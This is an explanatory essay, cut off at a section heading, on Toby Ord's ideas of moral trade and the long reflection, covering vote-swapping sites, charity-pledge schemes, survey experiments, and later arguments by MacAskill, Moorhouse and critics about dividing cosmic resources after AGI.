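# Moral trade and the long reflection: Toby Ord's two ideas and the division of the future

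## Ord's everyday bargains: how moral trade works

Moral trade and the long reflection are two ideas from the philosopher Toby Ord. Moral trade, from 2015, is an exchange that people can make because their moral views differ, and it can leave each of them thinking the world is better. The long reflection, from 2020, is a long period of thought before humanity makes irreversible choices about its future. Other writers, chiefly William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse at the research group Forethought, have since applied both ideas to who should get what after artificial general intelligence.

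Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Either might speed up science and industry enough to make settlement beyond the solar system practical. People would then have to divide up the matter and energy of the stars and galaxies that a spacefaring civilisation could reach, which are usually called cosmic resources. They disagree about what these resources are for. Someone who thinks every additional happy life is good might want to fill every reachable galaxy with happy people, while someone else would rather leave most galaxies as they are. The same star cannot satisfy both of them, so they must fight over it, let one side decide for everybody, or reach an agreement.

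Moral trade is one account of how people with different moral views might reach agreement. The examples in *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) involve friends, colleagues, voters and donors, and the mechanism is easiest to see at that scale. The paper does not discuss AI or space.

### Two bargains

Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of animals in the meat industry. Her friend Paul gives 10 percent of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries. He likes plenty of meatless dishes but usually eats meat, which is slightly less trouble, and he thinks animals do not count morally. Victoria is frustrated that he won't make such a small sacrifice, and Paul feels much the same about her not donating. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will start donating 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty. Either can end the arrangement at any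 time, and they check with each other once a year on how it is going.

Neither has changed the other's mind. Paul still would not give up meat for the animals' sake, but he thinks his new diet is well worth the trouble because it leads Victoria to give several hundred dollars a year to the poor. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to such causes and would not have given 1 percent of her income for the poor alone, but by giving that modest sum she roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

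Victoria and Paul have different priorities, but Ord's other pair, Rebecca and Christopher, directly oppose each other. Rebecca defends the right to bear arms, Christopher wants gun control, and a gun control bill is before Congress. She plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting the bill, and he plans to give $1,000 to a charity supporting it. An onlooker remarks that the two gifts will cancel out. Both think well of Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, so they give it the combined $2,000 instead, which leaves the balance between the bill's supporters and opponents unchanged.

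The two donations don't have to be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he and Rebecca could each redirect $1,000 to Oxfam, and he could still give the other $9,000 to his campaign. They also don't have to agree on how effective the two campaigns are. In a footnote, Ord supposes that each plans to give $1,000 and thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca then thinks Christopher's $1,000 cancels only $500 of hers, so without a deal the two gifts together are worth $500 to gun rights. With a deal, Oxfam gets $2,000. She should accept if a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as it does with her campaign, and the same reasoning applies to Christopher.

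The same arithmetic works for any ratio. If a donor thinks her own side is *k* times as effective as the other, the trade is worthwhile to her when she values a dollar to Oxfam at more than ½(1 − 1/*k*) times a dollar to her campaign. At *k* = 1 the threshold is zero, so any good Oxfam does is enough. The threshold never rises above one half, even for a donor who is sure that the other side's money achieves nothing.

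### What counts

Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". He calls it pure when both parties regard the result as morally superior, and mixed otherwise. Both vignettes are pure trades, although Victoria and Paul each make a small personal sacrifice. If Victoria simply paid a stranger to stop eating meat, the trade would be mixed, because the stranger would gain only money.

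The definition excludes some exchanges with good moral results. Two charity directors who swap a car for a website redesign may both think the swap makes the world better, but it was possible because one needed a car and the other a website. The definition also includes some less obvious cases. Two women who both believe that one's own family comes first may still have something to trade, because each has a different family to put first.

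In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, a 2025 draft, the Oxford political scientist Krzysztof Pelc defines moral trade more narrowly than Ord, counting a trade as moral only if each party would rather the other shared her beliefs. That excludes a Jewish and a Christian colleague who cover each other's shifts on their holy days, since neither wants the other to keep a different sabbath. Ord's wording includes them, and later writers on the subject have followed his broader usage. But Pelc's criterion identifies a real difference from ordinary commerce. A lover of blueberries is glad that somebody else prefers raspberries, because it leaves more blueberries for her. Victoria, however, would be better off by her own lights if Paul came to agree with her about animals, and he too would prefer that they agreed, so a trade only partly makes up for their disagreement.

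Ord points out that moral trade fits within existing economics, since economists count moral preferences among a person's preferences. But they have paid it little attention, and hardly any institutions exist to help people do it.

### The default, and the room for a deal

Ord represents a possible trade as a graph on which each point is something the two parties could do, separately or together. A point's height measures how choiceworthy that option is on the first party's moral view, and its distance to the right measures the same on the second party's view. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option is better on one view and at least as good on the other. A neutral onlooker would hope that the parties pick a Pareto optimal option.

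The default point represents what would happen if the parties made no deal. Each party judges her gain against it, so people trading freely will accept only options above and to the right of it, which are better on both views. This rules out some Pareto-optimal options, because they are very good on one view but worse than no deal on the other. When several options remain, the choice among them depends on how well each side bargains, and bad bargaining can lose much of the possible gain.

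Sometimes no single option is better than the default on both moral views. Two people might plan to spend Sunday afternoon on separate moral projects. They would get far more done together, but each thinks joining the other's project is slightly less worthwhile than working alone on her own. If the occasion recurs every week, they can take turns. If it comes only once, Ord offers two ways out. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose working apart scores 5 on each view, while joining forces on either person's project scores 9 on her view and 4 on the other's. Neither joint plan beats working apart on both views, but a coin toss between them does, because its expected score is 6.5 on each. So does any lottery that gives the first person's project a chance of between 20 and 80 percent.

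The other solution is a side payment. The two work on the second person's project, and she redirects part of her charitable giving to a cause that the first person prefers. If that lowers her score by 1 point and raises her partner's by 3, the scores become 7 and 8, which both prefer to the coin toss. Ord expects side payments to do better than lotteries in cases like this. However, both methods require that the size of the gaps between scores be meaningful, not just the ranking of options, and on some moral theories it is not.

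### Who could take part

Moral trade most easily suits consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, since most of them do not mind who brings about a good outcome. Deontologists, who hold that some acts are required or forbidden whatever the results, cannot trade away a duty, but none of the vignettes requires this. A deontologist may care more about not eating meat herself than about what Paul eats. But if her reason is that it is wrong to make animals suffer, she presumably sees at least some value in his stopping. One might object that Paul's motive spoils this value, since he stops only to get Victoria's money sent to the poor. Ord answers that societies routinely give people non-moral reasons to behave well, such as prison for murderers, and that few deontologists object.

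For virtue ethicists, who start from character, Ord draws on Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, perhaps at first for the wrong reasons. So a year without meat might make Paul more compassionate.

Deontologists may even make the best trading partners, since someone with a rigid rule against lying and breaking promises is easy to trust. Most forms of consequentialism, by contrast, would require people to accept the other side's concession and withhold their own when nobody can enforce the deal and no reputation is at stake.

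### Obstacles and replies

Trust is the main practical difficulty, and Ord divides it into two kinds. The first, *factual trust*, is confidence that the other party is doing what she promised. This is easy at a greengrocer's, where goods and money change hands on the spot, but harder when someone has promised to change what she eats for a year. Ord suggests familiar remedies. Friends can take each other's word. Strangers can ask for donation receipts each year and stop keeping their side of the deal if none appear, which makes the trade a repeated game that rewards honesty. Or both parties can put money in escrow and forfeit it if they break the deal.

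*Counterfactual trust* is confidence that the other party would not have done her part without the deal. Paul might have been about to give up meat anyway, or Victoria to raise her donations. The other would then have kept their side of the deal for nothing, and no receipt could reveal it. Contract law doesn't help, and long agreements make the problem worse, because people can hardly say what they would otherwise have been doing in ten years' time. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in deals that run for a year or so between friends, or between people of known character, who can believe each other's sincere guesses. This is a narrow group, and including friends is awkward because he also observes that counterfactual trust in ordinary trade is weakest among friends, who might well have done the favour for nothing.

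The remaining objections Ord considers are about whether the trades would do good. A deal may please both parties but make the world worse in the view of people outside it. Ord grants this, but thinks it very unlikely that such harms would outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade, particularly as many deals will also please outsiders. His reply is weaker where some views are not represented among the traders.

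A deal could also be bad on the correct moral view, if there is one, even if nobody holds that view. Ord finds it more likely that people's moral views cluster near the truth, so deals that are good by those views tend to be good in fact. If people's views are systematically wrong, then moral education and strength of will also make things worse, and moral trade is hardly the main problem.

Someone might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. Ord compares this to an insured driver becoming careless, and accepts that such behaviour could cancel out a good part of the gains from moral trade in some areas. He does not think it could make moral trade harmful on balance, because people who believed their offers did more harm than good would stop making them. This argument seems too quick, because donors may not find out about the harm. A donor who pays one man to give up meat sees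 that he has stopped, but may never hear of the others who started eating it in the hope that another donor would pay them to stop.

Ord doubts that the gains from moral trade could match those from ordinary trade, on which cities and technology depend, because one kind of trade may already capture the main gains and counterfactual trust is hard to establish. He still thinks the gains could be large, and points to opposed charities with budgets of billions of dollars a year. He offers no total, since the parties measure their gains on different moral scales and nobody knows how to add them up.

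### Markets in votes and donations

Legislators often trade votes. Ord's clearest examples among the general public come from American presidential elections, where websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair introduced voters to each other in 2000 and 2004. A supporter of the Green candidate Ralph Nader in a closely fought state would vote for the Democrat Al Gore. In return, a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader, who needed 5 percent of the national vote to qualify his party for federal funds. The trade gave Gore an extra vote in a state where it could affect the result, without reducing Nader's national total.

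Eight days before the 2000 election, California's secretary of state threatened to prosecute the owners of another vote-swapping site, voteswap2000.com, and they immediately switched off its matching system. In *Porter v. Bowen* (2007), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that the threat had violated the First Amendment. The judges reasoned that vote buying is a sale for private profit, whereas vote swappers can gain only a slightly better chance of the result they want.

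The ruling removed a legal obstacle but did not solve the problem of trust. Voteswap2000.com had matched 5,041 people in its four days, and because the ballot is secret, nobody knows how many kept their word. Ord suggests that people who swap votes need to trust each other only until both have voted, which is much more reassuring in a legislature, where votes are public, than in a polling booth. The two sides were also uneven in number. *One reason votepair.org hasn't paired many voters*, a blog post from the 2004 campaign, counted 2,300 pairs matched and 19,700 people still waiting, mostly supporters of the Democrat John Kerry in states that were already decided. Vote swapping continued anyway. Fortune (2016) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to swap by election day in 2016, including a student in Ohio who wanted to vote Green and a Republican lawyer in California who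 opposed Donald Trump.

Repledge, a website from the 2012 presidential campaign, was a business based on Rebecca and Christopher's bargain. Donors would pledge money to a candidate and name a charity. The site would cancel equal sums on the two sides, send that money to the charities and pass any surplus to the candidate who had raised more. In an example from Nonprofit Quarterly (2012), $60,000 for Barack Obama and $50,000 for Mitt Romney would become $100,000 for charity and $10,000 for Obama. The design also dealt with factual trust. Its co-founder explained in *Repledge Advisory Opinion Request* (Zolt, 2012) that a payment company would approve every pledge in advance and charge all the cards at the end of the drive, so no donor had to rely on another's honesty.

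Eric Zolt, a tax law professor, had written to ask the Federal Election Commission (FEC) whether this was legal. According to the FEC's *Certification* (2012), the commissioners split 3–3 on each of two draft answers, so they gave him no answer. Ord's account ends there, with the site still offline. A month after Ord's article appeared, the commissioners told Zolt in the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015) that he could go ahead.

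He never did. In *Getting money out of politics and into charity* (2020), Eric Neyman reports Zolt's explanation that the political parties would very likely sue despite the ruling, and that building such a site would cost about a quarter of a million dollars. Pelc, who also cites the founder, blames a lack of funds and puts the cost in 2012 at $2 million. Neyman, then a graduate student, was trying to build a successor called Pact. In *Status update* (2021), he describes sending about 2,000 emails to campaign donors. Five people answered his survey, all Democrats, and three were interested. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Double Impact Project*, a 2025 post about a newer site of the same kind, he explained that Pact had ended mostly because it was nobody's first priority.

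Readers of these posts repeatedly raised one flaw. A donor who cares mainly about charity, and expects the Democrats to raise more on the site, can pose as a Republican. Her $100 goes to charity, as she always intended, and so does $100 from a sincere Democrat. Counterfactual trust fails in this market because the Democrat has given up a campaign donation in exchange for her withholding one she was never going to make. Neyman suggested sending half of every pledge to the named candidate regardless, which would make lying expensive but also halve what the charities can receive.

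### Would people agree to it?

Pelc put the question to Americans in two survey experiments during the 2024 presidential campaign. In the first, 2,244 people imagined having $100 to give to a political cause. A stranger named Taylor was about to give $100 to the opposing cause, and a friend proposed that both send their money to a charity instead, such as a children's hospital. Half of the respondents considered donations to the parties, and 86.2 percent of them agreed to the deal. The others considered donations for and against abortion rights, and 73 percent agreed.

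For the second study, Pelc tried to make the offer less attractive. He recruited 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days of the campaign, from 1 to 4 November, and replaced the hospital with the upkeep of public parks. Some 83 percent still accepted. Strong partisans were less willing than moderate ones (78 against 88 percent), but it made almost no difference whether the other donor was a moderate or a committed opponent. In theory, a committed opponent is a better trading partner because she gives up more. Pelc suggests that dislike of committed opponents may cancel this advantage.

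Before answering, half of the first sample read a short text on how members of Congress trade votes. Pelc had expected this to make the idea seem normal, but it made people less willing to trade, and the drop was mostly among those who leaned towards deontological reasoning. When asked for their main reservation about the party deal, 305 of 1,122 people said they did not trust Taylor to keep it, and only 44 said they would be betraying their beliefs. For the abortion deal, 256 people distrusted Taylor, fewer than the 329 who said either that they would be betraying their beliefs (140) or that people should not make deals over political or moral beliefs (189).

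These majorities probably overstate the demand. The $100 was imaginary, so a respondent who would never have given it to a party lost nothing by sending it to a hospital. Respondents also knew from the script what Taylor intended to do with the money, so they didn't have to wonder about the other side's intentions, the doubt that Ord considers hardest to remove. Neyman's donors were real and had no such assurance, though cold emails rarely get many replies, whatever the proposal.

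## The long reflection: think first, then decide what to do with the cosmos

Moral trade takes people's moral views as they are. Victoria and Paul can both gain from their bargain even if one of them is wrong about animals, but the bargain doesn't help them find out who. This hardly matters for a year's meals, since either can stop at any time. But people who divide up galaxies may be unable to undo the division. Ord's second idea is that humanity should work out what it wants from the future before it makes choices it may be unable to reverse.

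### Three stages

Ord set out the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, meaning those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy it, as would an irreversible collapse of civilisation or an irreversible dystopia. Ord put the risk this century at about one in six in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

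He imagines humanity as a single, well-coordinated agent whose strategy would be to reach existential security, then carry out the long reflection, and finally achieve its potential by building the future it had chosen. In the interview he compared this to a household that puts out its fires, installs alarms and sprinklers, and only then decides what to do with its resources.

Existential security is "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Ord shows why it matters that the risk stays low with a calculation quoted in full in *What is existential security*, a forum post about the book. If the risk stayed at 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only 5 percent of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1 percent to 0.9, then 0.81 and so on, the risks of all future centuries would add up to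 10 percent (1 percent divided by 0.1). Humanity would then have just over a 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord thinks such a decline could be easier than it sounds, because better institutions and a better understanding of the risks would also protect later centuries.

Security comes first because, at a steady risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a 10,000-year reflection.

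The ultimate aim of the second stage is to settle which kind of future is best, but people could act before they had settled it. They would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aim before each bold step that might cause lock-in, meaning an early decision that later people cannot undo. Redesigning human biology and settling other galaxies are two such steps. In a 2020 interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord added that people would have to decide how to govern a growing number of planets, and whether their scattered civilisations needed a constitution to keep them from war. He described a public conversation that people could join if they wished, while others got on with their own projects. His model in the book is the Renaissance, when intellectual work in many fields went on for several centuries while ordinary life continued.

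### The case for waiting

MacAskill had already made the case in two podcast interviews in 2018, and MichaelA collected the main passages in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). MacAskill started with the history of moral error. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery because he thought some people could not live well without it. Later generations will probably find equally bad mistakes in today's views. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog applies this to space in *For A Deep Reflection*. Settlers who left a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery across the galaxy, those who left sixty years ago would have taken segregation, and those who left today might take factory farming.

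Errors in moral theory could do as much damage as errors of sympathy. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of totalism and critical-level views, which value populations differently. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while critical-level views add up how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a civilisation fills the galaxies with people whose welfare is 0.5. Each person adds half a point to the value of the universe under totalism but subtracts half a point under the critical-level view. If the critical-level view is correct, a civilisation that expanded because it accepted totalism would make the universe worse with every star it settled.

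On Earth, people have been able to correct some of their moral mistakes, though often after centuries of harm. Settlers in other galaxies could not be called back. We seem to lose little by waiting. MacAskill compared the delay to the time a person spends thinking before committing to a career. If civilisation lasts a billion years, a reflection of 10,000 years would take up 0.001 percent of that time.

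The delay looks small because the calculation compares it with the whole future. That comparison will not persuade someone who cares mainly about people alive now and wants them to benefit from the technologies that the reflection would hold back.

### How long, and before what

In the first interview, MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in the second, "a million years or something". The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years in its research agenda. Ord wrote "centuries (or more)" in his book, and allowed longer for a decision about settling other galaxies. These figures differ by a factor of thousands, but most illustrate how much time humanity could spare and are not estimates of how long the work would take.

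Ord was more specific in the summer of 2026, in his comments under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai. He thought the reflection would ideally last thousands of years. He had also calculated an upper bound of millions of years, after which humanity would start to lose appreciable fractions of the future. He did not want a formal structure, because people had done philosophy without one for three thousand years and trying to design the process could leave it stuck. People would hold back only from radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. They could take such a step once they were sure the risk was low or unavoidable, or once they had found a safer version.

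He also clarified, after some earlier uncertainty, that he had meant the reflection to come before superintelligence, and that he thought MacAskill had too. He argued that humanity can think well without taking the risk of building superintelligence, because it could develop many narrower and safer tools like Wikipedia and theorem provers.

His memory of MacAskill's view does not fit the 2018 interviews well. In one, MacAskill described a civilisation with "vast intelligence compared to what we have now", and in the other he wanted AI systems to do moral philosophy and supply arguments while people kept the final judgement. Whether the reflection comes before or after superintelligence matters a great deal in practice, because reflecting first requires every AI developer to stop short of superintelligence for thousands of years. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposes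 a much shorter delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that a 60-day wait would put off superintelligence by about four months.

### Control and stagnation

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) objects that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices, correlated across people and over time, add up within a few decades to changes that would take enormous effort to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks this would amount to world government. He also doubts that the reflection would ever end. People would get used to a static world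 of debate about values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going forever.

Ord replied in 2026 that Hanson was attacking a straw man, since neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology and choices. In the book, Ord had already favoured only the binding international rules needed to stop people in one or two countries from jeopardising everyone's future.

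Ord's reply removes the need for a total ban, but it doesn't refute Hanson's premise that small changes can add up to irreversible ones. If that premise is right, a society that forbids only radical steps will still drift, and it may have lost some of its options by the time it decides. Ord seems willing to accept drift, because he thinks the same messy process produced the moral progress of the past. Enforcement also looks harder than his reply suggests. A single laboratory or ship's crew could end the reflection for everybody, so someone would have to monitor every country for thousands of years.

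The EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, argues that the first two stages may be hard to separate, because measures that reduce existential risk often close off moral options too. A worldwide system for catching bioterrorists, for example, would make extinction less likely but might also keep whoever ran it in power. Ord concedes in the book that existential security itself locks in a commitment, and he suggests making that commitment very difficult, but not impossible, to overturn, as with a constitution.

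The disagreement with Hanson may be partly about values. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the same site, one commenter points out that Hanson is not trying to make the future good by present human standards. He therefore has little reason to accept the drawbacks of a period meant to do that.

Another critic, in the forum post *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, worries that people would reason less well if the reflection halted economic growth as well as space settlement. War and commerce punish people who misunderstand the world, and engineering rewards habits of careful reasoning that philosophers can borrow. Without these pressures, the critic argues, ideas would spread because they are fun to believe or make the believer look good. Academics already work under similar conditions, since their careers depend on their peers' opinions, whereas a firm with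 false beliefs loses money. The critic adds that in an economy that does not grow, one person can gain only at another's expense, so people would use moral arguments to fight for a larger share.

The critic also finds a conflict within MacAskill's plans. In *What We Owe the Future*, he wants people to migrate fairly freely, because their moves are evidence about which societies are better. But he also considers limiting the population of any one country so that it cannot conquer the rest. Such limits would cut off this evidence in the places where most people wanted to live.

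The critic admits that a halt to growth is only one reading of the proposal. Ord rejects that reading, and wrote in 2020 that "life and progress in most areas would not be put on hold". Over thousands of years, though, growth might have to stop anyway. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year becomes about 400 million times larger in a thousand years, and it is hard to see how a civilisation confined to one solar system could keep that up. The objection therefore has some force against a reflection of the length Ord prefers, but much less against one of a century or two. The critic proposes reflecting while settling other galaxies, but this gives up the main choice that Ord wants to protect.

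### Politics, accidents and human flaws

Arden Koehler, who interviewed Ord in 2020 with Wiblin and colleagues, suspected that a worldwide conversation about the future would turn into ordinary, tribal politics. Ord agreed that current political discourse was very poor. He wanted a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, which is a much higher standard than a settlement that gets today's powers to stop fighting. He was hopeful partly because philosophers and authors already discuss ideal futures, while hardly anyone is fighting over them yet, and that may stay true for a while.

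That is a modest hope, because Ord also thought people might fight fiercely once they realised they could put their answers into practice, which is when the conversation would matter most. If some disagreements could not be resolved, he would accept the best achievable compromise. The value of moral trade in space therefore depends partly on whether reflection would bring agreement.

Lukas Gloor, who writes about preventing future suffering, questions how much the prospect of reflection should count in present decisions. Some people argue that anyone unsure about morality should prioritize preventing extinction, because the survivors can then think carefully and leave space empty if they conclude that they should. In an essay that MichaelA quotes, Gloor replies that this protects against suffering only in the case where protection is least needed, because thoughtful and modest altruists in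 control of the future will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from accidents that pass a point of no return before compassionate people have any control.

Ord's definitions answer part of this objection, because existential security includes safety from unrecoverable dystopias as well as from extinction. Gloor's point still matters for setting priorities, since deflecting an asteroid keeps humanity alive to reflect but doesn't make careful people more likely to be in charge. Gloor grants that keeping options open has some value, but thinks it has less than its advocates suppose.

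Dai's objection applies even if the careful people are in charge. In the post that drew Ord's comments, Dai (2026) lists eight human flaws that more thinking time would not cure. People have no workable moral theory. They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and do not realise how bad. Flattery and plausible arguments easily mislead them, and much of their moral behaviour is a competition for status that discourages careful thought. They also understand too little about the nature of philosophy to know how to improve at it. Dai therefore proposes a "Long Self-Correction", in which humanity would try to repair itself before using extremely powerful technologies, with no guarantee of success.

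Ord welcomed this as part of the same project, though he was unsure what it would mean for humans to be bad at philosophy. The two disagree mainly about the order. Dai thinks humanity can be secure only once the correction is largely complete, because flawed people might reason their way to a wrong conclusion they could never escape, or stop reflecting too early out of overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He kept his order of stages but conceded that it is a simplification.

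Both of them rest their hopes on the moral progress of the past few thousand years. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people judging this progress use values that came from it. Another commenter on Dai's post raised a concern that extra time cannot remove, which is that what a person learns first affects how she interprets everything she learns later. Two reflections that start out almost alike could therefore end in violent disagreement.

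### Deep reflection and viatopia

Some writers connected with Forethought would keep the reflection but have AI do much of the thinking. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, AI that speeds up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Bentham's Bulldog extends the idea to ethics in *For A Deep Reflection* and suggests that AI-assisted thinking might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. The name "deep reflection" drops the assumption that the process must be long.

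A deep reflection would avoid most of what would be lost by waiting, and nobody would have to restrain the whole world for millennia. But it reverses Ord's order, because humanity would have to build the technology before reflecting on it. People would also need some way to tell whether the AI was reasoning well about morality or only persuasively. In 2018 MacAskill thought it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then act on it. By contrast, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) recommends letting AIs make most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested, provided that they can revise their values in response to moral argument.

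A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* replied that any step of reasoning may contain an error, so people who reason for a long time without checking their conclusions against the world are likely to end up badly wrong. AI makes this problem worse if it speeds up argument more than experience. Even if a society receives a thousand years' worth of philosophy in a month, it will still take decades to learn what it is like to grow old under the arrangements it recommends.

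MacAskill has since proposed a more general goal, which he calls viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a halfway stage at which society is heading for something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that is. People could agree on a good position for humanity without agreeing on a destination, just as a teenager who does not know what to do with her life can still see that a good education will help. The long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia would look like.

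MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design a perfect society and aim for it, but later generations have usually found such designs appalling. Protopians, a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one by one. MacAskill thinks this will not be enough when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once, because people will have to decide which matter most. For instance, they might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain time for wiser decisions.

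MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, and public debate in which the better arguments tend to win. Few people would object to any of these, which makes viatopia easier to support than a reflection lasting thousands of years. But viatopia is also much less specific. Ord names the steps that humanity should put off, so anyone can check whether it has put them off. People could argue indefinitely about whether their society is on track for a future that nobody can yet describe. MacAskill also lists the ability to gain from trade, which people would need if they still disagreed after reflecting for as long as they liked.

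## Splitting the galaxies: moral trade after AGI

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people would probably still disagree. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they ask how humanity could reach a future nearly as good as the best it could feasibly achieve. Most people might discover the correct moral view and act on it, or only some might do so and trade with everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse put most of their hope in trade.

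Their main example is a division of the universe. Most people have common-sense values and want something like today's world, but with plenty of everything and without its worst faults. A small minority are total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. The majority turns the Milky Way into its own utopia, and the minority does the same with every other reachable galaxy. Each side gets a future close to the best it could have. They would probably make the deal before settling much of space, so they would be trading claims to places nobody had visited.

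### Why reflection might not bring agreement

People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this agreement is shallow, because such things are useful for almost any goal. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied preferences both want people to be healthy. With much better technology, each could pursue the final goal directly, and the most pleasant possible life might be a state of uniform bliss with hardly any preferences to satisfy. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under pressure from the American government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

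People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could still move much further apart. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres, but far apart after 100 miles. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* models reflection, in a footnote, as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time. A hundred times as much reflection would then leave people ten times as far apart. The model illustrates the worry but isn't evidence for it, because a random walk assumes that good arguments do not pull people towards any particular view.

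Their main argument is that ethics has many free parameters, or questions that a general theory leaves open. Suppose two people reflect for years and both become classical utilitarians. They still have to agree on what pleasure is, which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences is best. If there are no objective moral facts, it is hard to see why they would agree. They would also choose different ways of reflecting. One might trust her intuitions while the other prefers simple theories, and they might take advice from AI systems with different training.

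If there are objective moral facts, agreement is more likely, but the truth might be so strange that few people would act on it. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and a believer could similarly ask a superintelligence how to serve her religion without asking whether it is true. Someone planning to buy her partner a birthday present will probably still buy it even if she suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, she would see no reason to put her partner ahead of strangers.

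Some early readers replied that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what they want too. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this prediction to a six-year-old's confidence that she and her classmates will be best friends forever. In a comment on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse's (2025) summary of the essay, OscarD suggested that even if most people never look for moral truth, the few who do might persuade the rest over many generations. Moorhouse answered that the ideas that spread best may not be the true ones.

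How much this matters depends on how closely people have to agree. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), a companion essay, argues that a near-best future is a narrow target, which people could miss by getting a single important question wrong. If that is mistaken and many different futures would be about equally good, people could keep disagreeing about the details without losing much.

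### When both sides can gain

The galaxy deal works because a small share of all resources can satisfy common-sense values almost fully. Suppose the utilitarians start with 1 percent of every galaxy. They trade their 1 percent of the Milky Way for the majority's 99 percent of every other galaxy. Their holdings grow almost a hundredfold, while the majority gives up only galaxies it had little use for.

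But the majority does not gain much either. It already had 99 percent of the only galaxy it cared about, so even a mild dislike of what the utilitarians planned to build might make it refuse the trade. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes people who would be content if their own "neck of the woods" were as they wanted and nobody did anything morally repugnant elsewhere. Such people are easy to satisfy only if the other side's plans do not repel them.

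People might also trade because they want different places or can wait for different lengths of time. Some would want rocky planets to live on, and others would want to preserve the most beautiful parts of the cosmos. Some would take a safe claim near home, while others would gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens might already have settled.

These opportunities shrink when both sides have linear values, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much to them. If neither side cares where its galaxies are or when it gets them, every galaxy that one gains is a full loss to the other. Both can then gain only from a hybrid good, a single use of resources that scores well on both views. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

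For example, two groups with linear values might each hold half of all resources and see no value in what the other would build. If they use their shares separately, each achieves 0.5 of what it could have achieved with everything. If they put everything into a hybrid good that scores *h* on both views, each achieves *h*. The hybrid beats the split only if *h* is greater than 0.5.

The threshold stays the same when the shares are unequal, as long as the groups can pool part of what they own. Suppose one group has 90 percent of all resources, the other has 10 percent, and *h* is 0.8. If each group puts a tenth of the total into the hybrid, the hybrid yields 0.16 to each. The larger group rises from 0.90 to 0.96 and the smaller from 0.10 to 0.16.

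MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many hybrids would be this good, because the best use of resources on each linear view is probably very specific. They think the vast majority of experiences produce less than half as much value per unit of resources as the best ones. A carefully designed hybrid might do better than a typical experience, but it would have to rank near the top on both views. Views that look alike may be the hardest to combine. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but serve different gods, no act of worship will satisfy both, and either could probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

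So it matters how many people will have linear values. Few do today, and most of those are altruists. The behaviour of billionaires gives little support to the idea that great wealth will make everyone more altruistic once they run out of things to buy for themselves. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. Selfish wants can be linear too. A person might want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more happy copies of herself. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear values as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists would be only one in a hundred of those competing for galaxies, and not all altruists would have the correct view.

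### Goods that everyone values a little

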